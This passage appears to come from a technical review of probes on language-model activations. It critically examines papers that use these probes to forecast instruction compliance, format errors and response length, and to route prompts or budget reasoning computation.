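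Other work makes it plausible that different instructions have separate success signals. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) finds several directions that predict whether a model's output will be correct. These directions depend on the data and the task, and are often nearly orthogonal. Signals of factual success also transferred poorly from trivia to maths word problems, so it would be surprising if "include this word" and "write in lower case" shared a success signal.

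### Steering towards compliance

Steering can test whether the probe's direction affects behaviour. Heo and colleagues added a multiple of the direction to the last layer's activation at the end of the prompt. The direction came from a probe trained on all of IFEval-simple, and they chose the strength on a tenth of the data. For comparison, they also added random directions. The table gives the share of responses that complied:

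| Model | No steering | Probe's direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 57% | 59% | 55% |
| Llama-2-13B | 61% | 65% | 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 64% | 56% |
| Phi-3-mini | 71% | 74% | 63% |

Steering the model's activations along the probe's direction raises compliance by two to six percentage points. In one example, a résumé contained only one of three required keywords before steering and all three after. GPT-4's ratings of how well the responses did the task stayed level or rose slightly.

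The lead over random directions is larger, at four to eleven points, but much of it comes from random directions making the models worse. The researchers also steered on the same prompts they had used to train the probe. When they held out 30% of the data, the results were similar but slightly worse.

Heo and colleagues tried the opposite direction on two models. It lowered compliance to 54% for Mistral-7B and 60% for Phi-3-mini, two or three points below the rates with random directions. They say this difference isn't significant.

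The researchers steered the last layer, which limits what the result can show, because no later layer can carry the change to other positions. If they changed only the activation at the end of the prompt, as their description implies, steering could directly affect only the first token of the response. Any further effect would come from the model continuing after a different first token. In some reasoning models, changing the first word can make the reasoning several times longer or shorter, and a different opening might also make compliance more likely. Steering along the direction could therefore increase compliance even if the direction does not represent it.

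The steering results also don't show whether the signal is general or separate for each type, because the researchers computed the direction from all five types and applied it to the same five. A weighted sum of five separate signals could raise average compliance just as a general signal could. A better test would be to compute the direction from four types and use it to steer responses to the fifth.

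*SAIF* (2025) gives some evidence that there are several signals. It steers models on simple instructions, such as translating or summarising, using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Steering worked only with several features combined and their weights carefully chosen. On complex tasks, the steered models sometimes followed only part of the instruction. However, *SAIF* looks for features that make a model carry out an instruction, which may not be the ones that predict whether it will succeed.

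### Phrasing, familiarity or difficulty

To interpret the direction, Heo and colleagues changed prompts in three ways and measured how the activations moved. They took 20 prompts with words to avoid and wrote five new versions of each for every kind of change:

| What changed | How |
|---|---|
| Familiarity of the task | A task whose text the model finds more predictable |
| Difficulty of the instruction | A looser requirement, such as fewer keywords |
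| Phrasing | GPT-4 reworded the prompt and checked that the meaning stayed the same |

For each prompt, they averaged the activations of the five new versions and measured the shift from the original activation to this average. They then calculated the cosine between the shift and the probe's direction. In both Llama-2 models, the shifts from rewording aligned more closely with the probe's direction than those from the other two changes.

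The researchers conclude that the direction has more to do with phrasing than with difficulty, and suggest this is why rewording a prompt can make a model follow it. But the test measures only where the activations move. The paper doesn't report whether the models complied more often with the reworded prompts, or whether the prompts that moved furthest along the direction became easier to follow.

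A direction that mainly distinguishes types of instruction could also give this result. Rewording "do not include the following keywords" changes the words that identify the instruction, while using a more familiar task or a shorter list of words does not. Since all 20 prompts had the same type of instruction, the test can't separate this explanation from real sensitivity to phrasing.

### Early warnings of format errors

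Ashok and May trained probes to warn when a model is about to get the format of its output wrong. Such errors cause problems when another program has to read the response. They took questions from three datasets (Natural Questions, MS MARCO and TriviaQA) and told Llama-3.1-8B to answer either in exactly three numbered bullet points or in JSON, a standard data format, with certain required fields. A linear probe on layer 18 of 32, at the last prompt token, predicted whether the response would follow the format.

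The system makes a forecast only when the probe is confident. Let $c_i$ be the probability the probe gives to its preferred outcome for validation prompt $i$, $\hat y_i$ that outcome and $y_i$ what the model actually did. The researchers use the lowest threshold $q$ for which

$$\frac{\#\{i : c_i \ge q \text{ and } \hat y_i = y_i\}}{\#\{i : c_i \ge q\}} \ge 0.9$$

In words, at least 90% of the forecasts above the threshold must be correct on the validation data. Below it, the system makes no forecast and the model writes its response as usual. An invented example with 1,000 validation prompts shows the trade-off:

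| Threshold | Prompts with a forecast | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 78% |
| 0.8 | 300 | 86% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 91% |

Of these three thresholds, the system would use 0.9 and say nothing about 900 of the prompts.

JSON errors were harder to forecast than bullet-point errors. For JSON, the system made forecasts for a little over 8% of the prompts in two datasets and for none in the third. At least 84% of its forecasts were correct in each dataset where it made any, so its accuracy may have been below the 90% target. Ashok and May describe the method as having a provable guarantee, but the theorem they cite covers how often a set of possible outcomes contains the right one across all cases. It doesn't guarantee the accuracy of the subset of forecasts that pass a threshold.

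The paper doesn't report how often the model got the format wrong, so we can't compare these accuracies with the accuracy of always predicting success. We should judge an early-warning system by the share of format errors it catches and the share of its warnings that are correct.

Refusals were easier to forecast. On a set of malicious and harmless prompts, the system made forecasts for more than 83% of them, and over 90% of those forecasts were correct. But whether a request is malicious is usually apparent from its text, and there is no text baseline for comparison.

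Ashok and May also report that their probes do worse when the model writes longer outputs. The correlation between output length and correct forecasts is only -0.061, so length accounts for about 0.4% of the variation. The effect is plausible because a model has more chances to break a format in a longer output, but the correlation is too weak to show that long outputs are a serious obstacle.

The same kind of probe couldn't forecast whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Ashok and May suggest that predicting a wrong answer requires knowledge the model lacks, while a format error depends only on what the model writes. That can't be the whole explanation, because other probes forecast success on factual questions well above chance. Ashok and May's questions had only two options, so lucky guesses would also have made the outcomes harder to predict.

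The researchers forecast the model's final answers to multiple-choice and sentiment questions so they could cut chain-of-thought reasoning short, and they tested transfer to new datasets only for these forecasts. They didn't test whether a probe for bullet points also works for JSON, and Heo and colleagues' results suggest it might not. The general method worked on other models, including a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, and the forecasts were better for the 70-billion-parameter Llama than for the 3-billion-parameter one.

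### Counting the instructions

Prompts often contain several instructions, and their number alone is useful for predicting whether a model will follow them all. If a model follows each instruction with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it follows all $n$ instructions with probability $0.9^n$, which is 59% for five and 35% for ten.

Harada and colleagues measured this decline with ManyIFEval, a benchmark that combines each of 216 tasks with one to ten compatible instructions. Keeping the task the same while adding instructions separates the effect of the number of instructions from the effect of the task. All ten models they tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, became less likely to follow every instruction in a prompt as the number of instructions grew.

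They then forecast the share of prompts for which a model would follow every instruction. A logistic regression that used only the number of instructions had an error of about 10% on combinations it hadn't seen. When trained on prompts with up to nine instructions, their approach forecast the success rate for ten instructions with an average error of 0.03. About 500 graded prompts were enough for these forecasts.

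Harada and colleagues forecast an average over many prompts rather than the outcome for each one, so their errors can't be compared with a probe's AUROC. But the number of instructions can also rank individual prompts. In the example with a probability of 0.9, the number of instructions alone would give an AUROC of 0.71 on a dataset with equal numbers of prompts for each $n$ from one to ten. A compliance probe tested on such prompts would have to beat that, and preferably also beat a text baseline that used both the number and types of instructions.

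Single instructions are easier for newer models. Heo and colleagues put small models' success rate on IFEval at around 30% to 40%. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 80.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 85.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. A probe for these models would have far fewer failures to learn from, unless the prompts combined several instructions or included difficult ones, such as precise length limits.

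### Instructions about length

A model told to write 300 words rarely writes exactly 300, so researchers usually measure how far off it is. For a target of $c$ words and a response of $L$ words, Zhang and colleagues use the relative error $|L-c|/c$. A 240-word response to a 300-word instruction has an error of 20%. Turning this error into a yes-or-no compliance label requires choosing a tolerance, such as 10%.

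LARFT uses reinforcement learning to reward responses close to the target length, and at the same time teaches the model to count the words in its own responses. For Qwen2.5-7B, LARFT reduced the average relative error on one benchmark from 31% to 11%, while reinforcement learning alone reduced it to 17%.

Training a model only to count words hardly changed how well it followed length instructions. Qwen2.5-3B's score rose from 46.0 to 46.8 out of 100, and Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 40.9 to 40.7. Zhang and colleagues call this a gap between cognition and action. When reinforcement learning followed the counting training, scores were an average of 3.9 points higher than with reinforcement learning alone.

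Zhang and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-7B plans the length of its responses. They compared the original model with a version trained with reinforcement learning alone and another trained with LARFT. Using 100 prompts with target lengths between 128 and 512 words, they trained ridge probes to predict each response's actual length from the activation at the first generated token. In all three models, the correlation between predicted and actual length was negligible in the shallow layers and rose sharply around layer 10 of 28. The correlation was highest for the LARFT model, which they interpret as better planning.

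There is a simpler explanation, because the prompt states the target. A probe that only detected this number would predict the actual length fairly well, and would do so better the more obedient the model was. If the model's errors are unrelated to the target, the correlation between target and actual length is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

where $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of the targets and $\sigma_e$ that of the errors. Targets spread evenly from 128 to 512 words have a standard deviation of about 111. If the errors' standard deviation fell from 100 words to 35, the correlation would rise from 0.74 to 0.95 without any change in what the probe detects. The LARFT model's higher correlation may therefore show only that it follows length instructions better.

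The sharp rise around layer 10 is also inconclusive, because a probe for the stated target could show the same rise. A model needs several layers to move the target number from the middle of the prompt to the position where the probe reads.

To forecast compliance, a probe would have to predict the error $L - c$, or whether that error will fall within the tolerance. The researchers could test this by giving the model many prompts with the same target, say 300 words, and checking whether the probe predicts which responses will be too long or too short. Because the target would not vary, any correlation would have to come from something else, such as the topic or a length the model had planned.

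## Using the forecasts to decide how much computation to spend

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens for a question that a smaller model would have answered correctly in a few hundred. Whoever runs the models could use forecasts from the prompt to avoid some of that cost. There are four decisions to make, and they need different forecasts:

| Decision | Forecast needed |
|---|---|
| Which model answers | Each candidate's chance of success, to weigh against its cost |
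| How much reasoning or how many samples to allow | How much the chance of success rises with each extra amount |
| Whether to skip written reasoning | The chance of success with and without it, or the answer that the reasoning would reach |
| In what order to process requests | The length of each response |

### The expected gain from more computation

The decision to use more computation on a problem should depend on how much the extra computation would raise the chance of success. A low chance of success isn't enough reason on its own, because the model may fail however long it tries.

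Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Learning How Hard to Think*, built a method on this idea. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, and a checker can recognise a correct answer. Then $b$ attempts succeed with probability

$$1-(1-p)^b$$

and attempt number $b$ adds $p(1-p)^{b-1}$ to the chance of success. Take three invented problems and compare one attempt with five:

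| Problem | One attempt | Five attempts with a checker | Gain | Majority vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeless ($p = 0$) | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0% |
| Borderline ($p = 0.3$) | 30% | 83% | 53 points | 16% |
| Easy ($p = 0.95$) | 95% | Almost 100% | 5 points | Almost 100% |

Four extra attempts raise the chance of success a lot on the borderline problem, very little on the easy one and not at all on the hopeless one. A rule that gave the most computation to the problems with the lowest predicted success would use it all on the hopeless problem.

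The last column shows the case where there is no checker and all wrong answers are the same, so extra samples lower the chance of success on the borderline problem. The gain therefore also depends on how the final answer is chosen from the samples.

### Dividing a budget of samples

Damani and colleagues predict $p$ for a batch of problems, then hand out samples one at a time, each to the problem with the largest expected gain. For the borderline problem above, the first three samples have expected gains of 0.30, 0.21 and 0.15. For the easy problem, the gains are 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002, so it rarely gets more than two samples.

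The researchers tested this on programming problems with a 15-billion-parameter coding model. The predictor was a small neural network that took the model's activations at the end of the prompt as input. With an average budget below eight samples per problem, using its predictions to allocate samples worked much better than giving every problem the same number. With larger budgets, the batch method did worse than equal allocation.

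The cause was small errors on hopeless problems, which made up half of the dataset. If the predictor gives a hopeless problem a 1% chance, its first sample seems to be worth 0.01, more than the third sample on the easy problem or the eleventh on the borderline one. The estimate also falls slowly, so the 70th sample still seems to be worth 0.005. Much of a large budget therefore goes to problems that the model can't solve. Damani and colleagues fixed this by grouping problems with similar predictions and giving each group a fixed number of samples. At every budget, this did better than giving all problems the same number of samples.

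AUROC wouldn't reveal this failure, because forecasts of 0% and 1% for the hopeless problems can give the same ranking but lead to very different amounts of computation.

On maths problems, of which only 5% were hopeless, the method did as well as splitting samples equally, but with 25% to 50% fewer samples, once the budget reached eight per problem. This is limited evidence about probes because the researchers assumed a perfect checker that picks out any correct answer, which they acknowledge is usually unavailable. They also fine-tuned the language model to make the maths forecasts, so the predictor wasn't a probe on frozen activations.

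For ordinary chat, using the forecasts saved at most 10% of the computation, and even perfect knowledge of how much each prompt would gain from extra samples would have saved only 15% to 25%. Extra samples improve most chat responses by similar small amounts, so reallocating them among prompts helps little.

### The routing rule

Lugoloobi and colleagues use probes to choose which model will answer. For each prompt $x$, their rule picks the model $i$ with the highest value of

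$$\hat p_i(x) - \lambda \hat c_i$$

Here $\hat p_i(x)$ is the predicted chance that model $i$ succeeds, and $\hat c_i$ is its average cost on the training problems, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for a given saving, and at $\lambda = 0$ cost is irrelevant.

Suppose a cheap model has a cost of 0.1 and a strong one a cost of 1.0, with $\lambda = 0.2$:

| Problem | Cheap model | Strong model | Choice |
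|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly easy | 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78 | 0.93 − 0.20 = 0.73 | Cheap |
| Harder | 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28 | 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65 | Strong |
| Nearly hopeless | 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01 | 0.03 − 0.20 = −0.17 | Cheap |

The rule chooses the strong model only if its chance of success is at least 0.18 higher than the cheap model's, which is $\lambda$ times the difference in cost. The rule therefore compares gains, using two separate forecasts. It sends the nearly hopeless problem to the cheap model because the strong model's extra computation probably wouldn't help.

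The comparison is reliable only if the probabilities are calibrated. If the probe for the strong model overestimated the chance of success on the first problem by 0.06, the strong model would score 0.79 and be chosen.

The rule also assigns each model the same cost on every problem. A reasoning model writes much more on some problems than on others, so adding a forecast of reasoning length might improve the choices, but the paper doesn't test this.

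### Routing between five model settings

Lugoloobi and colleagues routed maths problems between Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. For each setting, they took the majority answer from five samples. They based the costs on the prices of Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open models.

They compared the router with random choice and with an item response theory router, which works from text embeddings. They also calculated the results of an oracle, which knows in advance which settings will succeed and picks a cheap one. The table gives the probe router's results at the value of $\lambda$ that roughly matches the best single setting on each benchmark:

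| Method | MATH | Cost | GSM8K | Cost | AIME 2025 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7% | $3.28 | 94.5% | $0.43 | 10.0% | $0.04 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 86.6% | $4.00 | 90.0% | $0.39 | 40.0% | $0.07 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 | 93.3% | $0.82 | 83.3% | $0.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.4% | $18.43 | 88.4% | $1.39 | 56.7% | $0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 | 94.4% | $2.14 | 93.3% | $1.74 |
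| Random choice | 88.7% | $15.76 | 92.0% | $1.00 | 43.3% | $0.52 |
| Item response router | 92.0% | $38.60 | 94.1% | $2.01 | 80.0% | $0.95 |
| Probe router | 92.1% | $12.56 | 94.5% | $0.47 | 93.3% | $1.13 |
| Oracle | 95.7% | $6.44 | 97.8% | $0.42 | 93.3% | $0.55 |

The paper's headline result is that, on MATH, the router matches the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort and costs about 70% less. But using medium effort for every problem saves 71% without any probe and loses only 0.6 percentage points of accuracy.

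Medium effort is therefore the fairer comparison. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the router reaches 91.7% accuracy for $10.35, excluding the cost of reading the prompts. It is 0.3 points more accurate than medium effort and 12% cheaper. The paper also tests a simpler rule that uses Qwen2.5-Math-7B when its probe gives at least a 0.6 probability of success, and GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort otherwise. This rule matches medium effort's accuracy and costs 17% less. These savings are useful, but much smaller than 70%.

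The best evidence that the probes help is the result at $\lambda = 0$, where the router ignores cost. There the router solves 93.1% of the 5,000 MATH problems, about 55 more than the best single setting, for 35% less money. That lead is too large to be due to chance, so the probes must distinguish some of the problems on which the models' results differ.

On GSM8K, routing saves no money because Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone is as accurate as the router and slightly cheaper. The router sends only 47% of the problems to this model and 49% to GPT-OSS-20B at low effort, although Lugoloobi and colleagues say it identifies Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the best choice. The paper's text also prices Qwen2.5-Math-7B at $0.34 and high effort at $2.40 on this benchmark, while its tables give $0.43 and $2.14.

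### The AIME saving and the choice of λ

The paper reports a 37% cost saving on AIME 2025, but going from $1.75 to $1.15, the prices in its text, is a 34% saving. Using the more complete figures in the table, the saving is 35%.

The test's small size is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. High effort solves 28 of the 30 problems, and medium effort solves 25. The oracle also solves 28, so no setting solves a problem that high effort misses. To match high effort, a router that mostly chooses between these two settings only needs to use high effort on the three problems that high effort solves and medium effort misses. The probe router sent 16 problems to high effort, and 16 problems picked at random would have included all three about 14% of the time.

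At lower budgets on AIME, the router doesn't beat medium effort. It costs $0.54 to reach 83.3%, while medium effort reaches the same score for $0.49.

Lugoloobi and colleagues varied $\lambda$ and reported the resulting accuracies and costs on the test problems. They don't describe choosing a value on validation data, so the main savings they report come from picking a good value after seeing the test results. The chosen values differ by benchmark: 0.10 for MATH, 0.53 for GSM8K and 0.04 for AIME. Someone running a service would have to fix $\lambda$ in advance, without knowing which benchmark a query resembles. With $\lambda = 0.2$ everywhere, accuracy stays close to the best single setting on MATH and GSM8K but drops from 93.3% to 86.7% on AIME.

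This makes the 35% saving on AIME little more than an illustration. The issue matters less on MATH, which has thousands of problems and where nearby values of $\lambda$ give similar results.

The oracle's lead on MATH, 3.6 points of accuracy at half the cost, also overstates how much better probes could get, because the oracle chooses models using the actual outcome of each vote, including the lucky ones. If a cheap model's majority vote is correct on a problem half the time, the oracle uses that model only when the vote is correct, which no forecast from the prompt can do.

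### What the router costs to run

To compare the models, the router has to run every prompt through all of them. Lugoloobi and colleagues include this cost in their fuller results, and it is small. On MATH, they report a cost of $77.88 for a baseline that generates answers with all five settings. The five settings' separate costs add up to $77.49, so reading the prompts presumably accounts for the remaining $0.39. That is 3% of the router's total cost, but it reduces the saving over medium effort from 12% to about 9%.

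The router is best suited to short maths problems with long solutions. If the prompt were a 50,000-token document with a short question about it, reading it in all five settings would cost about 3 cents at the same prices, while five 2,000-token responses from GPT-OSS-20B would cost 0.3 cents. Choosing a model would then cost far more than the router could save.

Token prices also leave out some costs. The operator must keep all the candidate models loaded and ready, and needs access to their activations, which commercial services usually don't provide.

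*LLM Router* (2026) avoids some of this overhead by using an open model's activations to predict whether other models, including closed ones, will succeed. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) reads the last prompt token at layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the later layers don't have to run. It finds that simple classifiers on these activations can compete with more complex routers. Such a probe uses the activations as a description of the question, much as a text-based router uses an embedding, rather than as a reading of the answering model's state.

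### Text-based routers and checks on the answers

Lugoloobi and colleagues compare their probe-based routing with only one text-based method, the item response router, and they report one setting of it per benchmark. On MATH, that setting sends 94% of the problems to high effort, so it may put too little weight on cost. A more informative test would keep the same routing rule but replace the probe's forecasts with forecasts from TF-IDF or a good text embedding. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the saving depends on activations.

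*Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (2026) compares linear probes on a small model's activations with text embeddings, the model's next-token probabilities and its self-evaluation, on both familiar and new kinds of question. Its measures include AUROC, but the money saved by routing also depends on the models' prices and on how often a stronger model succeeds where the small one fails.

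*Routing Without Embeddings* (2026) routes prompts with regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. This kind of router uses almost no computation and doesn't need to run a model on the prompt. Any probe used for routing should outperform it by enough to justify its extra computation.

Waiting for the answers gives a router more information. The expensive baseline in Lugoloobi and colleagues' paper measures how well a model's five answers agree:

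$$1 - \frac{H_i(x)}{\log K}$$

where $H_i(x)$ is the entropy of model $i$'s answers and $K$ is the number of samples. The score is 1 if all the answers match and 0 if they are all different. On GSM8K, using it in place of the probe's forecast raises accuracy to 95.8%, compared with 94.5% for the probe router. But it costs $5.25 instead of $0.47, because all the models have to finish their answers before the router can choose.

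### Skipping written reasoning

Many questions don't need a chain of thought. To find them, *ThinkSwitcher* (2025) predicts a reasoning model's success rate with short and with long reasoning, and uses long reasoning only if

$$\hat y_{\text{long}} - \hat y_{\text{short}} \ge \tau$$

With a threshold $\tau$ of 0.1, a question with predicted rates of 0.93 and 0.90 gets short reasoning, as does one with rates of 0.05 and 0.03, while one with rates of 0.70 and 0.30 gets long reasoning. Forecasting the gain from long reasoning distinguishes borderline problems from hopeless ones.

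Ashok and May apply their confidence threshold to classification tasks, where the answer is one of a few labels. The probe predicts which label Llama-3.1-8B would give after reasoning. If the probe's confidence passes the threshold, the system returns that label and the model generates no text.

On 27 datasets, including multiple-choice questions, sentiment analysis and fact checking, the system cut the number of passes through the model by 65% on average. The smallest cut on any dataset was 4.7%. The largest loss of accuracy was 1.34%, and average accuracy rose by 0.46%. On 14 of the datasets, the system cut 63% of the passes without losing accuracy.

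Accuracy can rise even though the probe only imitates the model. Ashok and May found that the probe tends to mispredict the model's answer on questions the model is also more likely to get wrong, so some of the probe's errors correct the model's mistakes.

They also trained probes for multiple-choice and sentiment tasks on every dataset except the one they tested. The average cut in computation rose to 81%, but accuracy fell by 2.3%. Overconfidence on unfamiliar questions would produce both changes, because the probe would skip the reasoning more often and make more mistakes. But the two averages cover different sets of datasets, so part of the change may have another cause.

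The 65% saving is relative to full chain-of-thought reasoning. Telling the model to answer immediately would avoid nearly all of that reasoning without a probe, and might be almost as accurate on tasks like sentiment analysis, but the main experiments don't include this comparison. The method also works only on tasks with a fixed list of answers, and it can't help a user who wants to read the explanation.

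### Setting a limit on reasoning

Where a problem does need reasoning, a forecast could set how much. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DiffAdapt*, train a small neural network on the last layer's activation at the end of the prompt to choose one of three strategies. The strategies have different instructions, temperatures and token limits:

| Strategy | Instruction | Token limit |
|---|---|---|
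| Easy | Solve directly and check the answer | 40% of the maximum |
| Normal | Reason step by step | The full maximum |
| Hard | Reason strategically with limited resources | 50% of the maximum |

The researchers give the hard strategy less computation than the normal one because they expect the model to fail hard problems anyway, an approach they call "fail fast". If a problem is hopeless, extra computation has no expected gain, so it makes sense to use less.

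The training labels are less convincing because they record how often the model succeeds rather than how much it gains from more tokens. The network learns from ten sampled responses to each problem, and a problem counts as hard if the model's success rate is below a threshold, which is 0.60 for the DeepSeek models. A problem that the model solves half the time would therefore count as hard and get a lower limit, even though more reasoning may help on such a problem. The normal strategy, with the full limit, is used for problems that these models solve at least 85% of the time with low average entropy.

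Averaged over eight benchmarks, DiffAdapt still uses 22.4% fewer tokens than always applying the normal strategy for Qwen3-4B, and 9.7% fewer for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation. The researchers report that it is also more accurate than any fixed strategy for the ordinary reasoning models they tested. They don't compare the network with a text classifier trained on the same labels.

A perfect choice among the three strategies would raise Qwen3-4B's average accuracy by 7.2% over the best fixed strategy, but part of this gain is luck. The 7.2% figure comes from running all three strategies and counting a success if any of them solved the problem. If each strategy had an independent 50% chance of solving each problem, this method would give 87.5%, even though no way of choosing beforehand could do better than 50%.

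The paper also compares DiffAdapt with DEER, which checks the model's confidence in an answer at certain transition points during generation and stops the reasoning when that confidence is high enough. DEER used 27.5% more tokens than the normal strategy for Qwen3-4B and 53.3% more for the DeepSeek distillation. This result covers one method with one confidence threshold, so it doesn't show that checks during generation are worse in general. Such checks can use information that the prompt lacks, such as whether the model has already found an answer.

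In a separate timing test on 40 Olympiad problems, Qwen3-4B took 64 minutes without either method, 57 with DEER and 10 with DiffAdapt. A 22% cut in tokens is too small to explain a sixfold speed-up. The problems ran in batches of ten, and each batch had to wait for its longest response to finish, so most of the speed-up may come from the lower token limits cutting off a few very long responses.

### Detecting and reducing overthinking

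One use Sheng and colleagues suggest for their work on reasoning length is to warn that a model is about to overthink, so that a lighter model can answer instead. They altered ordinary questions from AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for chat models, using an attack designed to make reasoning models think for too long. Their probe predicted much longer reasoning for the altered questions.

The test shows that the probe responds to the attack, but a text classifier might detect the changed wording just as well. A forecast of long reasoning also can't distinguish overthinking from necessary work. A difficult proof and a trivial question with a distracting addition could both get a forecast of 5,000 tokens, but only the trivial question should go to a lighter model. To tell them apart, the system would also need to forecast whether the lighter model would succeed.

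The other use is to shorten the reasoning by steering. Sheng and colleagues subtracted their length vector from the activations on the easiest MATH problems and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The models wrote far fewer reasoning tokens and stayed about as accurate.

This second test used no forecast, because the researchers picked the easy questions themselves. Stronger steering sharply reduced accuracy on difficult science questions, so a working system would need to use a probe to decide when to steer. Sheng and colleagues describe both uses as possibilities that need more work.

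### Scheduling requests by length

Length forecasts can reduce the average wait without changing any response. Suppose a server writes 100 tokens per second and handles one request at a time. Three requests arrive together, needing 2,000, 100 and 100 tokens. If the server takes them in that order, they finish after 20, 21 and 22 seconds, an average of 21. If it takes the short ones first, they finish after 1, 2 and 22 seconds, an average of 8.3.

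Only the order of the forecasts matters when scheduling requests, so a predictor's Spearman correlation is more informative than its average error in tokens. Predictions of 1,200, 300 and 250 tokens would be badly wrong for every request, but the long request would still go last.

Wen and colleagues tested this with the prompt-only forecasts from OUTLETS, their length predictor. In their system, one unit processes the prompts and three others generate the responses. The usual method sends requests to the three units in turn, and each unit handles them in order of arrival. With OUTLETS, each request goes to the unit with the least predicted work left, and each unit starts with the response predicted to be shortest.

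At 100 requests per second, enough to overload the system, the slowest 1% of short requests took at least 59.8 seconds without OUTLETS and at least 39.0 seconds with it, a 35% reduction. Most of the improvement came from putting short responses first. Total output rose only about 3%, from 17,800 to 18,400 tokens per second, as we'd expect from a method that mostly changes which requests wait.

The 35% applies to responses under 800 tokens. Longer responses go to the back of the queue and may wait a very long time if short requests keep arriving. A service would probably need a rule that moves requests forward once they have waited too long. The order also hardly matters on a server with spare capacity, because requests don't have to queue.

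None of these savings was measured on a live service. Wen and colleagues used a realistic serving system but stress-tested it with stored ShareGPT conversations, and the routing and reasoning experiments used benchmarks. Real traffic mixes subjects and prompt lengths and changes over time, so it is a harder test for probes that transfer poorly to new kinds of question. An operator who updates a model also has to retrain its probes on newly graded responses, and none of the reported savings account for that work.
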